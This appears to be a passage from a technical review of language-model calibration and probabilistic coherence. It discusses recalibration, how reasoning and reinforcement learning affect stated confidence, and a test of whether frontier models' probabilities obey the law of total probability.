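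Some experimental evidence suggests that tuning affects models' sampling more than their ability to describe a distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to describe a known probability distribution and to draw from it. The tuned model's descriptions were within 0.10 of the target on all five tasks (measured by total variation distance, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap), but its samples did not follow the distribution it could describe. For such a model, verbal confidence and confidence measured by agreement among its samples would differ for the same event.

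### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Recalibrating a model takes much less compute than changing its training. The usual method is to collect the model's confidences on questions with known answers, fit a curve that maps each confidence to the observed accuracy, and apply that curve to its confidences on new questions. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped logistic curve, while isotonic regression allows any curve that never falls.

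Platt scaling can greatly reduce calibration error. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions about medical images. Platt scaling cut the ECE of their verbal confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) recalibrated GPT-5-mini on a task about humour in edited headlines. Platt scaling cut ECE from 0.329 to 0.031, but the Brier score fell only from 0.337 to 0.235. Always giving a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25, so the recalibrated scores were well calibrated but not very informative.

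Recalibration cannot correct the order of two confidences. Let $h$ be any strictly increasing curve. If a model gives heavy rain more confidence than rain, then

$$P(\text{heavy rain})>P(\text{rain})\quad\Longrightarrow\quad h\bigl(P(\text{heavy rain})\bigr)>h\bigl(P(\text{rain})\bigr).$$

Recalibrating with a strictly increasing curve keeps every violation of monotonicity under entailment and adds no new ones. If Matta and colleagues had recalibrated their agreement-based confidences this way, calibration error might have fallen nearly to zero, but the entailment violation rate would still have been 31.0%, and AUROC would not have changed.

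However, the size of the violations can change. Suppose a model gives heavy rain a probability of 0.8 and rain 0.7. Applying a temperature of 2 to each yes/no probability gives 0.667 and 0.604, so the gap shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.06. A study that reported only the average size of violations would show an improvement, although the model still rates heavy rain as more likely than rain. Isotonic regression can hide a violation completely, because its curve may have flat stretches that map two different confidences to the same number.

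Sums are different because recalibration can repair them as well as break them. In the sharpening example, applying a temperature of 2 to the three yes/no answers restores their original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 exactly. This works because the probabilities were coherent before training distorted them all in the same way. The same adjustment makes already coherent probabilities incoherent.

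In fact, no increasing curve except the one that changes nothing is safe for every coherent set. Suppose $h$ always keeps complements summing to 1, and does the same for any three exclusive events that cover all the possibilities. If $p+q+r=1$, then

$$h(p)+h(q)=1-h(r)=h(1-r)=h(p+q).$$

An increasing function that adds up in this way must be a straight line through the origin, and $h(0)+h(1)=1$ then implies $h(p)=p$. Fitting a curve to improve calibration therefore does not guarantee coherence, even when the curve gives perfect calibration on the questions used to fit it.

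The argument about order holds when the same curve acts on each confidence separately, as with a True/False score, but not for temperature scaling over several options. Suppose one question has two options at 0.5 each, and another has four at 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the first question's top probability is still 0.5, but the second's rises from 0.4 to 0.57 and overtakes it. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predict a different temperature for every token. Their method improved the calibration of RLHF models by 10 to 50% over earlier methods. It can also change the order of confidences, so it might repair some entailment violations and create others.

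Several newer methods use more information than a single confidence score. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to help calibrate its post-trained version without changing the weights. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) combines an objective that reduces overconfidence with one that preserves discrimination. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the model again, explicitly for calibration.

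Calibration also depends on the fine-tuning method. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with several methods, and calibration worsened under reinforcement learning and DPO but not under supervised fine-tuning. The DPO result may not carry over to ordinary preference data, because the rejected response in two of the tasks was always an empty string, which teaches a model to prefer any answer to none.

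Calibration can also change because accuracy changes. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) derived a model's reward from its own confidence. On GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 7B had an ECE of 42.9% before further training, 51.2% after ordinary RLHF and 41.9% after training on its own confidence. RLHF also lowered its accuracy by about 7 percentage points, which could account for most of the rise in ECE.

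### Was there any coherence to restore?

Several base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice tests, although their calibration depended on the format. It is therefore reasonable to speak of restoring calibration. But those tests are not evidence of coherence, and saying that a method does not "restore" coherence suggests that the model was once coherent.

When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above", their base models became much worse calibrated and chose that option too rarely. The models also did badly when asked, without worked examples, whether one of their own answers was true, typically giving it a probability near 50%. If a model gives about 50% to each of three rival answers, the total is about 150%, so base models can be incoherent too.

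No published study appears to put the same related questions to a base model and its preference-trained version and compare how well their stated confidence follows the rules of probability. However, results from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues allow an indirect comparison. They asked models for their confidence in each of four options separately. Exactly one option was right, so the four confidences should sum to 1.

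Calibration error limits that sum. Average accuracy over the four options is 0.25, and average confidence cannot differ from average accuracy by more than the ECE. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.021 for logit-based confidence, so its four confidences must have summed to between 0.92 and 1.08 on average.

The post-trained version had an ECE of 0.578 with the same plain prompt. ECE can't exceed the average distance between confidence and outcome, so the distances for the four options must total at least 4 × 0.578 = 2.31 per question on average. The right option can contribute at most 1, so the confidences in the three wrong options must sum to at least 1.31 on average. Coherent confidences would sum to 1 across all four options, so post-training made this model's confidence less coherent.

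But the base model could hardly tell right options from wrong ones, even though its confidences summed to about 1 on average. Its Brier score was 0.188, almost the same as the 0.1875 it would have got by giving every option a confidence of 0.25. Its sums could also have been too high on some questions and too low on others and still averaged about 1. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B is a better example, with a Brier score of 0.099 and an average sum between 0.89 and 1.11. After post-training, its average sum could have been anywhere from 0.70 to 1.30 with the plain prompt, so its calibration error doesn't show whether it became less coherent.

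The same calculation for verbal percentages shows that five of the six post-trained models with the chat template must have given the three wrong options more than 100% in total, on average. Among the base models, this is certain only for Gemma 3 27B, though it may be true of others. Post-training probably made verbal confidence less coherent in most of these models, but at least one base model was already badly incoherent. The comparison also can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the other stages of post-training.

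Tuning can improve coherence in a narrower sense, by bringing the summed probability of the suitable answers closer to one. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) gave models texts in which only certain words, such as "red" or "blue", could sensibly come next. Chat versions generally put more of their total probability on those words than base versions did. This probably reflects a better ability to do the task, since it concerns a single prompt and not the relation between answers to different questions.

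Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, but they measured internal representations, not stated confidence. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate whether the model treats a statement as true, false or neither. They then checked whether the estimates for statements $P$ and $x$ and the sentence "Given $x$, $P$" could all come from one probability distribution.

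In 12 instruction-tuned models, at most 0.21% of the pairs passed exactly, but most were close. The typical adjustment needed to make the numbers coherent was 1.5 percentage points for statements about the locations of cities, 5.2 for medical treatments and 6.2 for word definitions. Dies and colleagues also compared tuned models with their base versions on stability, meaning how often a belief survives when the model considers it alongside other statements it doesn't reject. The tuned versions were usually more stable, although the size and direction of the difference varied. A stable belief can still be incoherent, because the model may give it a probability that conflicts with those of its other beliefs.

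Dies and colleagues trained the probes on labelled true and false statements, so some of the coherence may come from that training. Their test also differs from the ordinary product rule because it uses a three-valued logic in which "Given $x$, $P$" is neither true nor false when $x$ is false.

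## What reasoning before answering does to confidence

"Chain-of-thought" can refer to a line in the prompt, the reasoning a model learns through RLVR, or a model's written thoughts about its own reliability. Studies of all three disagree about whether reasoning makes confidence more useful, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of confidence estimator.

### Two chains, two answers

Suppose a model's reasoning leads to answer A in 60% of samples and to answer B in the other 40%. After reasoning, the model assigns 99% probability to whichever answer it reached and 1% to the other.

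| Estimator | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Verbal confidence after the chain that reached the answer | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| Answer probability, averaged over all chains | 0.598 | 0.402 | 1.00 |

The 0.99 is the model's confidence given one particular chain. *CALIBER* writes this as $P(\text{correct}\mid x,z,\hat y)$, where $x$ is the question, $z$ the chain and $\hat y$ the answer. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate $P(\text{correct}\mid x)$, its chance of getting the question right. The law of total probability connects the two:

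$$P(\text{correct}\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{z,\hat y}\bigl[P(\text{correct}\mid x,z,\hat y)\bigr].$$

A good chain can therefore raise confidence and a shaky one can lower it, but the average over all chains should equal the confidence before reasoning. In the example, the average confidence after reasoning is 0.99. At most one of A and B is right, so at most 60% of the samples are right, and the stated confidence is too high by at least 0.39 on average.

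Like the verbal confidences in the 2026 study, the two 0.99s are conditional on different chains, so they are not strictly incoherent. But they fit the model's behavior poorly. If chains were right 99% of the time over many questions, two chains on the same question would agree at least 98% of the time. On this question they agree 52% of the time. A model that has written only one chain has no direct evidence of this disagreement.

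Agreement-based confidence avoids the problem by averaging over chains, but it can't detect a mistake that every chain makes. It can also conflict with the model's own judgement of its answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3-8B rate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions by how likely they were to be true. The answer it was most likely to generate got the highest rating on only 592 questions.

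### Asking for steps in the prompt

Step-by-step prompts mostly help when confidence is based on agreement between sampled answers. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, tested eleven models on nine datasets of mathematics, multi-step questions, planning and relational reasoning. They drew 40 answers per question at a temperature of 0.4. Some prompts had worked examples that gave only the answer, while others had examples that first gave an explanation in ordinary language, code or a mixture.

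Explanations significantly improved the Brier scores of the larger models (LLaMA-13B, LLaMA-70B, Codex, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4). Among the smaller models, the two Mistral models improved, but LLaMA-7B and three versions of Olmo-7B did not. These scores are averaged across three measures, which are agreement among the answers and two related measures of how spread out the answers are.

A better Brier score can come entirely from better answers, though. Suppose agreement is 0.9 on every question. If explanations raise accuracy from 60% to 80%, the Brier score falls from 0.33 to 0.17, even though the model's confidence stays at 0.9 and separates right from wrong answers no better than before. Explanations did raise accuracy in this study, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. Still, the result is in the same direction as the lower calibration error that Matta and colleagues found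 when they gave LLaMA-3-8B a step-by-step prompt.

The results look worse when confidence comes from the probability of the answer's tokens. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested seven models on MMLU twice, asking once for the letter alone and once for at least three steps of reasoning first. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter. With reasoning, it rose in all seven models, and it rose more on wrong answers than on right ones. ECE got worse in five of the seven, rising from 0.11 to 0.28 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. It improved slightly for GPT-4o-mini and for GPT-4o, where it fell from 0.13 to 0.11.

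Fu and colleagues then looked only at questions where a model chose the same letter both times. Accuracy on these questions cannot change, so any change in ECE must come from confidence. ECE rose in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's overall improvement therefore seems to have come from better answers.

Reasoning can raise a model's confidence even when the reasoning is wrong. One question asked which of four conditions is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model wrote that bradycardia (a slow heartbeat) is a symptom but then chose it as the answer, which was correct. Its confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than when it had answered directly. In another case, a fluent but mistaken argument led the model to give a wrong answer a probability of 94%, compared with more than 99% after correct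 reasoning, so the probability was still slightly informative.

The chain of thought has usually made the model's answer clear before the model writes its final letter. The letter's probability then mostly measures whether the answer follows from the chain. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this "implicit answer conditioning" in *The Cost of Reasoning*. They measured how well each confidence estimator ranked right answers above wrong ones for four models that answer questions about images.

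With step-by-step prompts, token probabilities became worse at this ranking, even where accuracy improved. Agreement among ten samples remained reliable and often improved. Logit-based confidence, the third estimator, gave mixed results. The pattern was stronger when Welch and colleagues compared an ordinary Qwen model with a version trained to reason. Because all three estimators were tested on the same models and questions, this is the clearest evidence that the effect of reasoning depends on the estimator.

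*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers a proof that longer reasoning inflates confidence. It assumes that the model picks an answer at the start and never revises it, and that its confidence rises with the share of the chain that supports that answer. Under these assumptions, a longer chain adds support and so raises confidence, but the answer is no more likely to be right. The first assumption, however, rules out revising the answer, which is what long reasoning is supposed to make possible.

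### Reasoning that considers alternatives

Models trained to reason at length state their confidence better than ordinary chat models do. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with chat models built on the same base models. Each model gave its verbal confidence by choosing one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Both groups reasoned step by step, so the comparison is between two kinds of reasoning.

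The reasoning models did better than their chat counterparts on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.042 and its chat counterpart 0.129, at almost the same accuracy. Higher accuracy can't explain every gain, because on NonambigQA, another set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its counterpart (57% against 64%) but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

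The count of 33 may be wrong because two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, have identical figures throughout the main results, presumably from a copying error. That puts six of the 36 comparisons in doubt, but the other models show the same trend.

Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning chains to find out which part mattered, then asked the model for its answer and confidence again.

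| Chain of thought | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 |
| Without reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" or "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 |
| No chain at all | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 |

Removing the alternatives made calibration about as bad as removing the whole chain. The edited chain contains only the points in favour of the final answer, so it resembles the committed reasoning that *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* assumes. In the example with answers A and B, a chain that contains only the case for A leaves the model 99% sure. If the chain also covers the case for B, the model has some of the information it would otherwise get only by sampling again, and it can state a confidence closer to 60%.

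Ordinary step-by-step reasoning did not bring this benefit. Yoon and colleagues also interrupted the models' chains of thought at every tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as their reasoning progressed. The chat models did not, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

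But a prompt can produce the better kind of reasoning without training. When the prompt included three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, the chat model GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy rose by less than two points. Making reasoning models continue by adding "Wait" to the end of their chains did not reliably improve results further. A chain's content seems to matter more than its length or whether it came from prompting or training.

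### Reasoning about the confidence itself

In the ablation above, having the model think about how sure it was before stating a number did little for calibration. Removing that part of the chain raised R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE from 0.042 to 0.063 on one dataset and lowered it slightly on the other. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, where they trained models to write an analysis of their confidence after each answer. Leaving out the analysis lowered accuracy but hardly affected calibration.

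Rewarding stated confidence has a much larger effect. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on factual questions with a reward that depended on both its answer and its verbal confidence. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell to 0.166. A model with the same accuracy that always stated a confidence of 0.358 would score 0.230, so besides lowering its confidence, the trained model had learned to tell some of its right answers from its wrong ones.

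Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a warning marker during its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Software can use a marker to trigger a lookup, but the marker isn't a probability, so the rules of coherence don't apply to it.

### Training on correct answers

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that RLVR makes models more overconfident in wrong answers. They trained Qwen3-8B, in its non-thinking mode, on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. The model's average confidence on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

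Fan and colleagues ran the same kind of training on the same model, as did Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Their results are noticeably better for RLVR. Each row below gives figures before and after training on correctness alone. The training problems were mathematical, except in the code row.

| Study | Tests | Estimator | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
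|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 5 mathematics sets | Token-based | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Ma and colleagues | 5 mathematics sets | Verbal | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| Fan and colleagues | 7 mathematics sets | Verbal | 43.9% → 70.6% | 0.472 → 0.199 | 0.644 → 0.775 |
| Fan and colleagues | 4 code sets | Verbal | 45.5% → 58.1% | 0.418 → 0.182 | 0.690 → 0.753 |
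| Wang and colleagues | 8 mathematics sets | Verbal | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.344 → 0.315 | 0.719 → 0.732 |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 general sets | Verbal | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.469 → 0.515 | 0.657 → 0.642 |

ECE fell in every row where accuracy rose, including both rows from Ma and colleagues, and rose in the one row where accuracy fell. As with Llama3-8B under PPO, we would expect this from a model that is nearly always almost certain. The last row is the most worrying for users because it covers trivia and reading questions unlike the training problems, and on these the model was slightly less accurate and worse calibrated after training.

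The evidence on discrimination conflicts. AUROC fell with both estimators in Ma and colleagues' experiment but rose in Fan and colleagues' experiment, which also produced a much larger gain in accuracy. Fan and colleagues trained each model three times, and the AUROC on mathematics varied a good deal between runs, so a single run could easily be misleading.

Ma and colleagues base their claim about overconfidence on positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362 with token-based confidence but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 with verbal confidence. The token-based figure is also hard to interpret. By the paper's formula, PCE adds up some of the same gaps as ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE, yet 0.362 is well above the ECE of 0.248. The researchers may have averaged over only the answers in the overconfident bins. In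 that case those bins became more overconfident, but they may also have held fewer answers.

### The conflict between accuracy and calibration

Ma and colleagues also prove that training for accuracy works against calibration. For one question, let $R$ be 1 if a response is correct and 0 if not, and let $\phi$ be the response's confidence. Their averages over the model's responses are the accuracy $r$ and the average confidence $c$. The penalty $\ell$ grows as $c$ moves away from $r$. The researchers compare the direction of the update that improves accuracy with the direction of the update that improves calibration, and obtain

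$$\langle\nabla J_{\text{acc}},\nabla J_{\text{cal}}\rangle=-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi).$$

A negative value means that the two updates conflict. This happens when the model is overconfident ($c>r$, so a higher $c$ raises the penalty) and correct responses have higher confidence than wrong ones (so the covariance is positive). Making correct responses more common then also makes high confidence more common, but reducing the penalty requires lower confidence.

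However, the formula holds accuracy fixed in calculating the calibration update, even though the other update is meant to raise accuracy. Suppose half of a model's responses are correct, and its confidence is 0.95 in the correct ones and 0.85 in the wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.90, which is 0.40 above its accuracy. If training then makes 60% of the responses correct, with confidence still 0.95 in correct responses and 0.85 in wrong ones, average confidence rises to 0.91, but the gap shrinks to 0.31.

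This holds more generally if the penalty is the squared gap, $(c-r)^2$. Let $d$ be the difference between the average confidence of correct and wrong responses. If accuracy is allowed to change as well, the same comparison gives

$$2(c-r)\,r(1-r)(1-d),$$

which is never negative for an overconfident model, because $d$ is at most 1. The calculation isn't in the paper, but it agrees with the table, where calibration error fell whenever accuracy rose. The paper's proof does explain why a reward for correctness gives a model no reason to lower its confidence, and why adding a separate calibration reward might interfere with learning to answer. It does not establish that RLVR makes calibration worse.

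Another of their propositions is that, without a term that encourages variety, the best possible policy always writes one single correct response. This is too strong, since a model that alternates between two correct solutions earns just as much reward. But the reward favours giving the same correct answer every time. This is fine on the training questions, where agreement-based confidence should rise to 1. If this consistency carries over to questions the model gets wrong, its confidence in those wrong answers will also be 1.

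### A handful of numbers

A model loses some of the information in its chain of reasoning when it writes its confidence as a number. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each training problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. In all three models, fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and they clustered at the same few high values whether the answer was right or wrong.

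Fan and colleagues measured the bunching of confidence reports with $1/\sum_v p_v^2$, where $p_v$ is the share of reports with the value $v$. If half the reports are 0.9 and the other half are 1.0, the result is 2. For Qwen3-8B, this measure was below 10 both before and after RLVR. Many right and wrong answers have the same confidence, and these ties lower AUROC.

They then computed confidence as an average over all the numbers the model might have written, weighted by probability, instead of using the one it wrote. For example, suppose a model writes "0.9" after two different chains, but had a 40% chance of writing "1.0" after the first and a 5% chance after the second. Its expected report is 0.94 after the first chain and 0.905 after the second. With no further training, this method raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.775 to 0.864 for the RLVR model and from 0.644 to 0.765 for the original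 one. The RLVR model's ECE barely changed, from 0.199 to 0.192.

The model could separate right answers from wrong ones considerably better than its written confidence scores suggested, but it was still overconfident. A poor AUROC for verbal confidence therefore doesn't show that reasoning gave the model no information about how reliable its answer was.

### Related questions

Nearly all of these experiments score confidence by comparing it with whether the answer was correct. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) similarly criticizes calibration research in general for judging confidence only by the accuracy of one final answer. It focuses on problems with several solutions, where a model can be too sure that it has found them all. This also involves coherence, since a model that is 90% sure its list is complete can coherently assign at most 10% probability to any solution that isn't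 on the list.

The usual estimators would also miss much of the incoherence that reasoning might cause. Option-letter probabilities and shares of sampled answers can't sum to more than 1. Yoon and colleagues asked for verbal confidence only in the answer the model had chosen, so they couldn't check whether its confidence across all the answers summed to more than 1. A model could improve on every measure in these studies and still give 0.99 to each of two mutually exclusive answers.

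Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each problem, nearly all with a stated confidence of at least 0.5. When two responses to the same problem give different answers, each with confidence above 0.5, the two confidences sum to more than 1. Comparing these sums before and after RLVR would show whether training on correct answers reduces the model's total confidence in conflicting answers, as coherence requires, or only makes the model surer of whichever answer it reaches.

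## Frontier models and the law of total probability

Few experiments on reasoning ask a model related questions and compare its answers. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, did this with seven models current in October 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The test uses the law of total probability,

$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z),$$

where $X$ is the event in question and $z$ runs over the possible states of something the model has to infer.

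The idea comes from Scientist AI, a proposed AI system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes its core, a predictor that can answer a question either directly or by averaging over possible explanations of the evidence. The two methods should give the same answer, and the predictor's training would push them to agree. Potash asked whether ordinary models already give the same answer both ways without such training.

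### Will the textile plant close?

Each of Potash's items gives a model some invented records. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Claims of this kind are true 30% of the time. Careful sources are right in 85% of their reports and careless ones in 55%, and 65% of all sources are careful.

| Source | Past reports checked | Correct | Current report |
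|---|---|---|---|
| Trokeil Staebras | 0 | – | will not close |
| The Vigoum Gazette | 3 | 1 | will not close |
| Braedrouth Triagiabraes | 5 | 5 | will close |

Here $z$ is whether the Gazette is careful or careless. The odds that it is careful start at 65 to 35, or about 1.86. Each correct past report multiplies them by 0.85/0.55 and each wrong one by 0.15/0.45, so its poor record cuts them to 0.32, which is a probability of 24%. The current reports raise that probability to 25.8%.

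If the Gazette is careful, its report is strong evidence against a closure, and the plant closes with probability 0.114. If it is careless, the probability is 0.374. Averaging over the two cases gives

$$0.258\times0.114+0.742\times0.374=0.307.$$

The model has to give five probabilities, each in a separate chat: that the plant will close, that the Gazette is careful, that the Gazette is careless, and that the plant will close in each of those two cases. These answers can be coherent without being accurate. For example, a model is coherent if it gives 0.5 for a careful Gazette, 0.5 for a careless one, 0.2 and 0.4 for closure in those two cases, and 0.3 for closure overall, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

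The sum covers both possibilities for the Gazette, so a mistaken belief about it can't cause a false alarm, unlike in the two-step check by Matta and colleagues, which uses only the correct intermediate answer. Potash also kept the true probabilities of $X$ and $z$ between 0.1 and 0.9, which makes it hard to pass by giving extreme numbers. A model that answered 0.5 to all five questions would still pass, so it matters that Potash also compared the answers with the true probabilities.

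Potash measures the gap in log-odds. If $D$ is the sum computed from the model's own answers, the residual is

$$r=\log\frac{P(X)}{1-P(X)}-\log\frac{D}{1-D}.$$

On this scale, doubling a probability from 1% to 2% counts about as much as raising it from a third to a half. Near a probability of one half, each 0.1 of residual equals roughly 2.5 percentage points. If a model gave the plant a 35% chance of closing and got the other four answers right, its residual would be about 0.20.

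### Unstable answers and persistent contradictions

A model's answers can violate the law of total probability just because they vary from one chat to the next. To separate this from real inconsistency, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Residuals of +0.4, −0.4 and 0 would suggest that the answers are unstable but don't contradict each other in any consistent way, while a residual of +0.3 every time would suggest a real inconsistency that asking again won't fix.

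In Potash's model, the residual for item $i$ in wording $k$ is $r_{ik}=\mu_i+e_{ik}$, where $\mu_i$ is the part that persists and $e_{ik}$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. An average over three wordings, $\bar r_i$, still contains a third of the noise variance, so Potash subtracts it:

$$\text{persistent residual}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i \bar r_i^{\,2}-\frac{\sigma^2}{3}}.$$

If the expression under the root is negative, the persistent residual counts as zero. A noisy but coherent model should therefore score about zero. Potash asked each wording only once, so the noise includes both the effect of the wording and ordinary randomness in the model's answers.

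All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. The mean residuals below cover 90 items, and the noise and persistent residuals come from the smaller set with three wordings.

| Model | Mean residual | In percentage points | Noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 500 |
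| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came within two percentage points of coherence on average, and their median gaps were 0.3 and 0.5 points. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, but both were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

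Potash detected persistent incoherence in Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and, to a very small degree, GPT-6.1 Sol. It detected none in Opus, but this doesn't show that Opus is the more coherent of the top two models. Opus's interval contains all of GPT-6.1 Sol's, and a small persistent residual is easier to detect in a model whose answers vary less.

GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual, but Potash attributes GLM's mostly to instability, which averaging several answers would reduce, and Gemini's to persistent contradictions. The estimates differ in that direction, but their intervals overlap a good deal. DeepSeek is a clearer case because its median residual was only 0.013, so it was nearly exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few.

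The persistent gaps mostly varied from item to item rather than going in one direction. On average, Haiku's direct answers were higher than the sums computed from its other answers, and Gemini's were lower. These average differences explain little of either model's persistent gaps, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not make either model coherent.

Repeating a question may help even less in other settings. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B for each stock-return forecast five times. It gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases, so averaging the repeats made its forecasts only slightly more coherent.

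### Calculations, verbal evidence and linked claims

Some of the items state every probability, while others describe them only in words, such as "usually" or "most sources are careful". The mean residual depended heavily on this and on the kind of problem:

| Problem | Evidence | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault diagnosis | numbers | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
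| Reports from sources | numbers | 0.000 | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| Fault diagnosis | words | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.110 |
| Reports from sources | words | 0.152 | 0.176 | 0.261 | 0.382 |
| Linked claims | numbers | 0.012 | 0.046 | 0.169 | 0.376 |
| Linked claims | words | 0.164 | 0.230 | 0.641 | 0.798 |

When an item states every probability, each question has one correct answer that the model can calculate. The correct answers satisfy the law of total probability, so a model that calculates well will be coherent even if it never compares its answers. The first two rows include only five items each, but the residuals were close to zero for all seven models.

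When evidence is given in words, the model has to supply its own probabilities, and it may not treat "usually" as 80% in every chat. Even so, six of the seven models had residuals of about 0.11 or less on verbal fault diagnosis, so vague wording can't explain all of the difficulty.

The linked claims were harder. Potash made them from HoVer, a collection of claims that require several facts to check, and replaced the real names with invented ones. One claim says that a company has its headquarters in a certain building, that it publishes a certain author, and that the author writes about certain subjects. The claim is true only if all three statements are.

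Small differences between chats can grow when probabilities multiply, which probably explains part of the difficulty. Suppose the three statements are independent, and a model assigns each a probability of 0.80 in the chat about the whole claim. It should then give the whole claim a probability of 0.80³, or about 0.51. If it assigns each statement 0.75 in the other chats, based on the same evidence, those answers imply 0.75³, or about 0.42. The difference of five points per statement produces a residual of 0.36 in log-odds.

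Models were sometimes incoherent on linked claims even when the items included numbers, because the calculations are longer and a model can make a mistake in one chat but not in another. DeepSeek's persistent residual was larger on items with numbers (0.36) than on verbal ones (0.19), although the intervals overlap.

A separate set of items on cause and effect shows how such a mistake can happen. A laboratory charged 300 batteries slowly or quickly, and used slow charging mostly on batteries from the production line where slow charging worked better. Of the batteries it charged slowly, 67.35% kept their capacity. If it had charged every battery slowly, 60.5% would have. When asked how likely a randomly chosen battery would be to keep its capacity if charged slowly, DeepSeek answered 67.35%, although its answers about the two production lines were all correct and implied 60.5%. Answering a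 different question in one chat was enough to make its probabilities incoherent.

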